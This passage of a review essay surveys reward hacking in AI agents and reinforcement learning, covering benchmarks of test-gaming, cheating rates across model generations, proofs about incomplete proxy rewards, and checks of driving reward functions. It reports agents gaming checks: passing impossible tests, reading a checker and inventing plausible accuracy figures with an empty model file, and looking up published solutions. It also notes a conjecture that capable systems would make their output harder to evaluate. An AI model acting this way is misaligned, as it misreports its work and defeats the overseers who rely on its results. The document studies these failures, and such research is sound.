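| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy, the tool and a rule that names fake packages | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt that names fake packages | 3 | 0 |
| The strict prompt and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The agents apparently needed both a rule that named the exact behaviour and an easy way to stop. With the strict prompt alone, 13 of Qwen's 16 runs avoided fabrication but continued until they hit the step limit. None of the remedies made the agents give up on a control project that could be installed.

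The most effective combination did not transfer easily to the original systems. It worked in SetupX only after Matter changed how the agent issues commands. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed after that change. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed the reminder after every step to make the tests pass. These are small samples from two impossible projects, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

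Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) report a similar pattern in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered unit tests to contradict the written task, so any pass shows that the agent ignored the task. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on repairs to real software projects. When they also let the agent stop and ask for human help, the pass rate on repairs fell to 9%.

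### Do more capable models do it more?

Pan and colleagues found that more capable systems often did worse on the true objective, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. In SpecBench, models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps, but even the best models had one.

The difference probably comes from whether the intended behaviour earns the highest score, which a more capable model can reach more easily. A correct SpecBench program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one doesn't need to cheat. At the motorway junction, stopping the car earns more than merging, so a better optimiser is more likely to stop it.

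Comparisons between language models are also mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer in their tests, cheated on 76% of one set of impossible repairs. But it cheated on only 2.9% of a set of short problems, and the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Luo and colleagues found the largest swings when they counted confirmed violations among passes on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. Among tasks that all the compared models passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

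Part of the fall comes from how Luo and colleagues count, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task is then no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But this explains only about 7 points of the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. The effect is even smaller for OpenAI, where the number of tasks with violations fell by 71 while the number of passed tasks fell by only eight.

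These results show that new generations of models don't always cheat more than earlier ones. They don't show why the rates fell, because Luo and colleagues did not test all the models under the same conditions, such as access to the internet or to a project's history.

### What training does

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Each task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The checker examined the right things but far too loosely, confirming only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

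The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher on all four kinds of task.

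This is strong evidence that the later training matters, because the two models share their architecture and original training data. Thaman points out that it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the two training processes differed in other ways. R1-Zero also lacked the example-based training that V3 received, which may have discouraged shortcuts. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also have higher rates, but these models differ in many other ways too.

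Capability alone can't explain Thaman's results. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. So heavy training doesn't have to produce frequent shortcuts if developers also train against them.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives more direct evidence that hacking grows when honest work earns too little reward. It follows small models during reinforcement learning, which can solve problems honestly for a time and then return to hacking. When the tasks were easier, one of two models never returned to hacking. Both returned sooner when the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update.

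### A higher rate or more chances?

An agent can produce more undesirable behaviour because it exploits a larger share of the loopholes it meets, or because it meets more loopholes:

expected number of exploits = number of opportunities × rate per opportunity

Suppose an older agent meets 1,000 opportunities and exploits 2% of them, which produces 20 exploits. A newer agent exploits only 0.5% of its opportunities but meets 100,000 of them, which produces 500. The newer agent is less likely to exploit any given opportunity, but its users have 25 times as many bad results to find.

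Published rates often mix the two. Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts cheated. If a model cheats in 10% of its passing attempts, a task with one passing attempt has a 10% chance of being counted as a violation, while a task with five has a 41% chance. Some models also need time to find a loophole. In the game-playing experiments of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), they often played several games before finding one and then used it almost every time.

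More search also gives the same agent more chances to find a change that improves only the score it can see. An earlier version of the SpecBench study asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. After 10 steps of search, the success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than on the real one, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

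Thaman's results on longer jobs are harder to explain by the number of opportunities for shortcuts alone. Agents worked through chains of up to seven linked tasks, and a shortcut on any task counted against the whole chain. The share of chains with a shortcut jumped at five tasks and then levelled off. At a constant rate of 1.7% per task, it would have kept rising steadily, with 6.6% at four tasks and 8.2% at five. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth task is the first whose result agents can't check themselves, because the grader uses hidden data.

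Opportunity may also help to explain conflicting results for the same model. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published solution in 57% of 731 runs. *Coding or Cheating?* gave the same model 20 repair tasks, three times each, in an environment with no internet access and no solution to find. The paper flagged searches by Opus 4.8 on only one task, and those were probably ordinary engineering. But nearly all of the eight other models searched for an answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks.

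For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not infer a general effect of model size from the rates of different models. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, how many runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

Thaman varied the opportunities for shortcuts and the difficulty of the tasks separately. Tighter checks and restricted access to files cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of completed tasks hardly changed. In another experiment, the available shortcuts stayed the same but the honest work became harder, typically taking 23 steps instead of 12. The rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable alone, but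 the rise across all 13 models suggests that a model that takes no shortcuts on easy tasks may still take them on harder ones.

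## Why can a finite set of tests not capture everything designers want?

In principle, a single test would be enough if it let a computer decide whether people would accept any given trajectory. A suite can be adequate even if it can return only a few patterns of results, such as the 2⁶ = 64 possible with six pass/fail tests, because a designer may only need a yes or a no.

The case against finite test suites therefore rests on how people build them. Designers test for qualities they have thought of and can measure, then train or select a system on the results. Researchers have made several arguments about what happens to the qualities left out, some of which they have proved under particular assumptions.

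### Leaving something out expresses indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If the quickest route runs through a vase of water, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything the robot could damage.

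Likewise, if the tailgating car's reward doesn't depend on headway, even a slight gain in progress favours following closely, no matter how much people care about the gap.

This follows from the definition of maximising, but it doesn't show that a system will disturb what the reward omits, since a vase in the far corner is safe. Amodei and colleagues add the empirical argument that side effects tend to be bad because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. That is plausible for an office, but it applies less clearly to headway, where there is no arrangement to preserve.

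They also consider penalising all change, so that nobody has to list what matters. But a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state has a reason to stop people from changing things. Designers can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though it is hard to say what "nothing" means for a robot holding a heavy box. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a small test environment for irreversible side effects, warns that such penalties probably depend on which variables the designer tracks, so the designer still has to decide what matters.

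### Effort moves to the measured tasks

Economists studied a similar problem in wages long before reinforcement learning became common. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to drill the basic skills that the tests measured.

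In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. The employer has imperfect measurements of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Suppose that an employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but not of higher-order thinking (task 2). The best bonus for basic skills is then proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on higher-order thinking gets harder for the teacher, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks compete and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the expression equals 0.5. If they support each other and C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂, it equals 1.5.

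An unmeasured task can therefore justify rewarding the measured one either less or more. If the two tasks compete strongly enough, the best bonus may be zero even when the employer can measure basic skills perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done without any such care is worthless, the best contract of this form is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality.

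This proof assumes that the builder likes working up to a point, and so puts in some effort even for a fixed fee. A driving policy trained from scratch has no such initial willingness to work. The model also assumes that, pay aside, the builder cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, so a stronger incentive for one task always draws effort away from the others. The shift towards measured tasks is therefore partly built into the assumptions, and the theorem concerns how an employer should respond to it.

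The parallel with AI came later. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with treating a reward model as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every case.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when pursuing part of an objective leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The AI system maximises a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L.

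Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. No attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 each for ad revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

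| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the total value rises and then drops below its starting level. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the proxy was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. As they point out, this result alone doesn't mean that the final state is bad.

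Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising every incomplete proxy eventually drives total value below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states above each level of value must be closed and bounded. They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It holds, for instance, if each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses and some technical requirements are met. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough; in the table, total value stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being stop at zero.

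The theorem also requires a fixed proxy and unlimited optimisation. A designer who stopped the recommender partway would be better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can keep improving the outcome by regularly updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently give the most value for the resources they use. This works only if the system doesn't change the world too fast between updates and doesn't waste resources. If it could waste them, the only choice with a guaranteed result would be to switch it off immediately.

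### Measured and unmeasured qualities

In their March 2026 preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang adapt the multitask model to AI systems and claim that some distortion is inevitable. In their model, a task's output has N qualities, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among the qualities. Each additional unit of effort improves a quality, but by less than the one before. The value to the designer is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by its true weight w.

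A trained system, they assume, behaves as if it maximised a similar sum with different weights, which they call effective weights:

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here r is the weight that the evaluation gives to a measured quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang claim only that the system's behaviour fits the formula, not that the system calculates any of this.

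Proposition 1 states that unmeasured qualities get less effort than the designer's ideal, that the overall division of effort therefore differs from the ideal, and that total value is lower. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide each effective weight by the true weight. The result is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and something larger for every measured one.
2. When the system has divided its effort as well as it can, a little more effort must add the same weighted amount wherever it goes. Otherwise the system could do better by moving effort. The same is true of the designer's ideal, with the true weights.
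3. Now suppose that an unmeasured quality gets at least its ideal effort. Since it has the lowest ratio of effective to true weight, the balance in step 2 requires every other quality to get at least its ideal effort too, and every measured quality to get more.
4. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. Every unmeasured quality must therefore get less than its ideal.
5. Because of the diminishing returns, only one division of effort is ideal, so any other produces less value.

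Suppose designers want three qualities, say correctness, speed and readability, but the evaluation measures only correctness and speed. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 3 units of effort to spend. All three qualities have a weight of 1 in the true value, and the two measured ones also have a weight of 1 in the reward. The true value is highest, at 3, when each quality gets one unit of effort.

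With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. With square-root returns to effort, the best effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the budget divides in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.25.

| λ | Effort on correctness and speed, each | Effort on readability | Readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 2.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 2.57 |

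At λ = 0.5, readability falls by 42% but total value by only 3.8%, because correctness and speed improve. At λ = 0.9, readability falls by 88% and total value by 14.5%.

The proof also assumes that the first bit of effort on each quality is so productive that no quality gets zero effort. Wang and Huang say that their conclusions hold without this assumption, but without it value does not have to fall. If correctness matters so much that the ideal is to spend the whole budget on it, the trained system will do the same and lose no value.

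They call the ratio in step 1 the distortion index, and propose using it before deployment to predict which qualities will get too little effort. The index is less precise than they suggest, because the effort a quality gets depends on how its ratio compares with those of the others. According to their first corollary, a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. But if the reward weights for correctness and speed were both 0.9 at λ = 0.5, each would still get 1.32 units of effort, more than the ideal of 1.

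### Does the problem grow with the number of tools?

Language-model agents often have many tools, such as a web browser, a database and a program for running code. Wang and Huang argue that every tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the output of the database is suitable input for the program. With T tools, if a fraction α of the pairs interact:

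N ≥ T + α × T(T − 1) / 2

Suppose a fifth of the pairs of tools interact and developers write one check per tool. With 10 tools, there are at least 19 qualities, and the checks cover at most 53% of them. With 100 tools, there are at least 1,090 qualities, and the checks cover at most 9%. By Proposition 2, coverage approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This result assumes that each quality costs at least some fixed amount to evaluate. A test of the whole task that responded to many interactions at once would violate that assumption.

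Wang and Huang also cite Proposition 1 to support their conclusion that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but the proposition shows only that some distortion exists. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, measuring one quality out of three reduces total value by 5.7%, while measuring one out of 300 reduces it by only 0.2%. The 299 unmeasured qualities all have the same effective weight, so the system divides effort evenly among them, as it should, and the measured quality gets only four times as much as each of the others.

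If the reward weight of the single measured quality rises from 1 to 300, as it might if the whole reward depended on it, the loss becomes 89%. So the damage depends on both the number of unmeasured qualities and how strongly the reward favours the measured ones.

Wang and Huang suggest testing their claim by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, already includes a version of the distortion index with a heuristic multiplier for the number of tools. With ten tools the multiplier is about 6.6, so any quality with a base distortion above roughly 0.15 gets the maximum score of 1.

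### Must a quality be either measured or unmeasured?

Wang and Huang argue that having a person read the whole transcript and give one overall rating instead would leave nearly all of the qualities uncontrolled, because a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), however sophisticated the evaluator.

This reply confuses how many numbers an evaluation produces with what those numbers depend on. Suppose the rating is the sum of correctness, speed and readability. It is a single number, so it satisfies Wang and Huang's assumption that evaluation is finite, but it depends on all three qualities. A system that maximises it will put one unit of effort into each quality, exactly as the designer would. The division into measured and unmeasured qualities therefore doesn't follow from evaluation being finite and has to be assumed separately.

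Real ratings probably respond to most qualities, but only weakly to some. If readability had a reward weight of 0.2 instead of zero, it would fall by 32% at λ = 0.5 instead of 42%, and total value would fall by 2.3%. The remaining distortion comes from wrong weights. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, in the same way. Raters struggle to distinguish an unwelcome correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, so the reward overweights user satisfaction.

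The strict division suits violation tests better. The six tests gave the same readings for both motorway cars, so following distance had zero weight.

### How large is the loss?

Good behaviour may carry over to qualities that nobody tests. For example, someone who understands a programming problem well will often write code that is both correct and readable. In Wang and Huang's model, the term (1 − λ)w represents part of this carry-over by giving unmeasured qualities some weight even without a reward. They also accept that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. They say some shortfall remains as long as the connection between the two is imperfect, but they do not prove it.

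In coding, there is some evidence that success on tests carries over to what the tests don't measure. Many of the passing patches in METR's study also satisfied the maintainers, and the more capable models in SpecBench had smaller gaps between their results on visible and held-out tests. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, which would show how much that behaviour depends on being scored.

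Even where distortion is inevitable, it may be small. The 3.8% loss at λ = 0.5 could be acceptable in exchange for an automatic evaluation that takes few resources to run. But the loss is small partly because the model adds the qualities together, so better speed compensates for worse readability. The same output would be worthless if code with a readability below 0.6 were impossible to maintain.

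In other models, a slight error in the reward can do much more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple world in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1, to reach a valuable goal. After reaching the goal, it must spend a long time in a state with zero reward. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. The agent then never reaches the goal and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

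Wang and Huang's result also depends on the budget being too small to cover every quality. If each quality in the example stopped improving after one unit of effort, a budget of 3 would cover them all without distortion. If qualities keep improving without limit, a larger budget still helps. With a budget of 300 at λ = 0.5, readability is 5.8, which is 42% below its new ideal of 10 but ten times what it was with a budget of 3. Readability can therefore improve steadily while still falling short of its ideal, in contrast to the decline in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

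An effort budget explains little about the tailgating car, because staying 60 metres back takes no more computation than staying 12 metres back. The car tailgates for a slightly higher reward, which the argument from indifference already covers. An effort budget better explains the behaviour of a coding agent, which has fewer steps left for passing tests if it uses some to write documentation.

Wang and Huang suggest that a sufficiently capable system would put some of its effort into making its output harder to evaluate, because this would bring more reward than further honest work. They present this as a conjecture, with only a partial proof.

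### When can a proxy not be hacked at all?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies allows this, a switch that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is still unhackable. Whenever it prefers one set of clean rooms to another, the preferred set includes at least one more of the other two rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. But a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. In this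 example, omitting rooms is safe as long as together they are worth no more to the owner than any single room the proxy includes.

The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe when the robot has only eight fixed choices of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

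Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is constant. This remains true when the set is limited to policies that come close to the highest proxy return, because it still contains a policy and all its slight variations.

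The argument is simplest when a policy can pick at random between other policies at the start of a run and follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing them in different proportions produces every return in between. Any third policy then has the same true return as one mixture and the same proxy return as another. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the two mixtures are the same for every third policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

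For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which needs to exclude the case where the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, and its return is a weighted sum of these counts. Along a line, the return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy cannot give two policies the same return without giving all of them the same return.

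Under the corrected theorem, a safe proxy exists, but a designer may not find it. Training usually adjusts action probabilities continuously, which looks more like the case where no useful safe proxy exists. But a neural network may not be able to make every small change in those probabilities that the impossibility theorem requires, and Skalse and colleagues have only partial results for infinite policy sets restricted in this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility for simulators. Even with the right reward, an inaccurate model of the world can reverse the ranking of two policies.

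A proxy can also be hackable without ever being hacked. A single reversed pair of policies is enough to make it hackable, even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that gets a low proxy return because it has solved climate change instead. That would count as a reversal, but it gives little reason to worry about the proxy. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some flawed rewards did not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a less strict definition, based on whether the policy that is best under the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy.

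Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Validation must use more than the proxy return, because a hackable proxy ranks at least some policies in the wrong order.

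## Can a reward function be checked before training?

A reward function is a formula, so a designer can check it without training a policy. They can invent two drives, compute the return of each and see whether the drive people prefer gets the higher return.

Knox and colleagues included this idea in a list of eight sanity checks, first posted in 2021. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

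| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that hint at how to drive instead of measuring results |
| Preference orderings | Two trajectories that the formula and people rank differently |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that earns it extra reward |
| Missing attributes | Results that people care about and the formula omits |
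| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result, such as a collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning of the formula until the trained policy looks right |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details, such as when a run ends |

All but two of the checks need only the reward formula and a description of the task. The exceptions are the loophole check, which needs a trained policy, and the check for trial and error, which is about how the designer works.

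Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 driving papers, ten of them in detail. The papers were published between 2017 and 2020, so the results describe the field at that time. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward, its discounting of later rewards, its time step and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues had to write to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

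### A crash compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues compared preference orderings using two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

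The reward published with the CARLA simulator shows how this can happen. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car gets 1 for every metre of progress and loses at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets about 500, while the parked car gets 0.

More recent rewards can fail the same test. Under CaRL's reward, a crash halfway along the route returns about 49, which is half of the 100 for a complete route minus the collision penalty of 1. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a policy that can finish the route still has a strong incentive not to crash. But a policy that cannot drive safely still gets a higher return for driving than for staying parked, so anyone who used the return to decide whether such a car should be on the road would get the wrong answer.

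The same test works on policies as well as single drives. Suppose one taxi service always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the share of the route completed gives both services 0.5 on average. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second.

### How many kilometres per crash?

A reward can rank the crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer looks for the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, and every other trip ends in a crash halfway, this indifference point satisfies:

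G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful 10 km trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns −45 and staying parked returns 0. Then p = 45 / 55, or 0.818, which means 4.5 successful trips for every crash. The trip with the crash also covers half the route, so:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (4.5 + 0.5) × 10 km = 50 km

A car that crashed every 60 km would therefore have a higher expected return than a parked one. If the car earns a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash return of −45 is 5 for progress minus a penalty of 50, which the car earns back in 50 km. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between collisions would need a penalty of 100,000.

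One published reward, written for crossing junctions, gives the same value of p. It was one of the two that ranked the crash below staying put. The car gains 1 for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. Where the view is clear, a run lasts at most 20 seconds, so a car that never moves gets −1. Ignoring the small time penalty while driving, p is 9/11, or 0.818. Crossing therefore has a higher expected return than waiting even if 18% of attempts end in a crash.

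Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would score driving above not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, and some calculations rest on an assumed route length. Reasonable changes to those assumptions are unlikely to close such a large gap.

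Designers had a practical reason to keep penalties low, since a heavy penalty can teach an untrained policy not to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. They also suggest expressing every term in money, so nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

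Neither calculation reveals anything about a tailgating car that reacts fast enough never to crash.

### Two drives that differ only in headway

The preference test can catch tailgating with a few lines of arithmetic if the designer compares the right drives. The two motorway drives described earlier differ only in headway, which is 0.4 seconds in one and 2 seconds in the other. Nearly everyone would prefer the drive with the 2-second headway. A reward with no term for following distance gives both drives the same return, so it fails the test, which requires the better drive to score higher.

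But someone has to think of the pair, and a designer who forgot following distance when writing the reward may well forget it again when testing. The check for missing attributes helps a little, because Knox and colleagues' list of things that driving affects includes people in other cars. A designer could go through the list and, for each item, invent two drives that differ only in how they affect it. For people in other cars, the difference might be following distance, but it might also be dazzling headlights or abrupt lane changes. The designer can see from the list whose interests to consider, but still has to work out what could harm those interests.

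Even when a reward includes following distance, comparing one pair of drives may not be enough to reveal a flaw. Another of the ten rewards gives 0.02 for each metre between the centre of the car and the centre of the nearest vehicle, up to 20 metres. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, a gap of 12 metres scores 0.33 and a gap of 60 metres scores 0.40, so the formula ranks the two motorway drives correctly. But a gap of 18 metres, a headway of only 0.6 seconds, also scores 0.40. Comparing headways of 0.6 and 2 seconds would reveal this.

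Knox and colleagues count that distance term as reward shaping, which means extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to good results. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Shaping can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied in detail separated it from the real objective. They generally advise rewarding results and letting the policy learn how to achieve them.

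A designer checking for shaping might therefore remove a headway term that they would add when checking for missing attributes. The right choice depends on why distance matters. If it matters only because it prevents crashes, headway is a hint, and a correctly weighted collision penalty already covers the result. But if the driver in front also has an interest in not being followed closely, headway measures something people care about for its own sake. Knox and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear in driving, where nobody has written down the true objective.

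In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) take a different view and recommend adding a continuous term for risky driving, based on either time to collision or headway. They consider time to collision more suitable because a short headway isn't necessarily critical. That is true, but for the same reason a time-to-collision term would not discourage steady tailgating. Only one of the papers they reviewed counted headway towards comfort.

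### Loopholes and trial and error

The loophole check starts with odd behaviour in a trained policy. The designer estimates the return of a trajectory that contains the behaviour, changes the trajectory as little as possible to remove it, and estimates the return again. If the original trajectory has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the odd behaviour. For a car that tailgates to prevent cut-ins, increasing the gap to 60 metres would lower the return by the value of the lost progress. The calculation is easy once somebody has noticed the tailgating.

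Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had already removed them, because all eight teams that described their process had worked by trial and error. Trial and error should remove behaviour that is obvious to whoever is watching, such as driving in circles, but it doesn't protect against behaviour that the designer doesn't look for.

A reward tuned by trial and error may also suit only the learning algorithm, scenes or length of training used in the tuning, and designers often train the final policy for longer than the trial versions. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases, when designers tune hints that are separate from the true reward, and when they correct the true reward because a policy's behaviour has changed their understanding of what they want.

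Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts as they designed rewards and found the same kind of overfitting. They also found that the experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation separately, which is a mistake because training maximises the total reward over a whole run.

A small game called Hungry-Thirsty illustrates the difference. Practitioners are known to struggle to design rewards for it. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

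Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.7 if it is only hungry, and 0 if it is thirsty. These rewards can give the highest return to an agent that never eats, although their order looks sensible because an agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat. An agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever it can gets about 0.64 per step. If the food is in the opposite corner, an agent that eats until it is thirsty, walks six squares to drink and walks back gets at most about 0.62. The designer would find this problem by comparing the two full trajectories, but not by rechecking the three rewards.

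### Automated trial and error

Language models can now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most promising one. Some of these systems check rewards before training. CARD, for example, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and tests whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures.

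This is the preference test without a person, and it can prevent a lot of wasted training. However, it compares only successes with failures. Both motorway drives reach their destination, so it would never compare them with each other.

The benchmark also shows that a simple check may predict little about how well a trained policy performs. In one round, a system called Eureka produced eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the check before training, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

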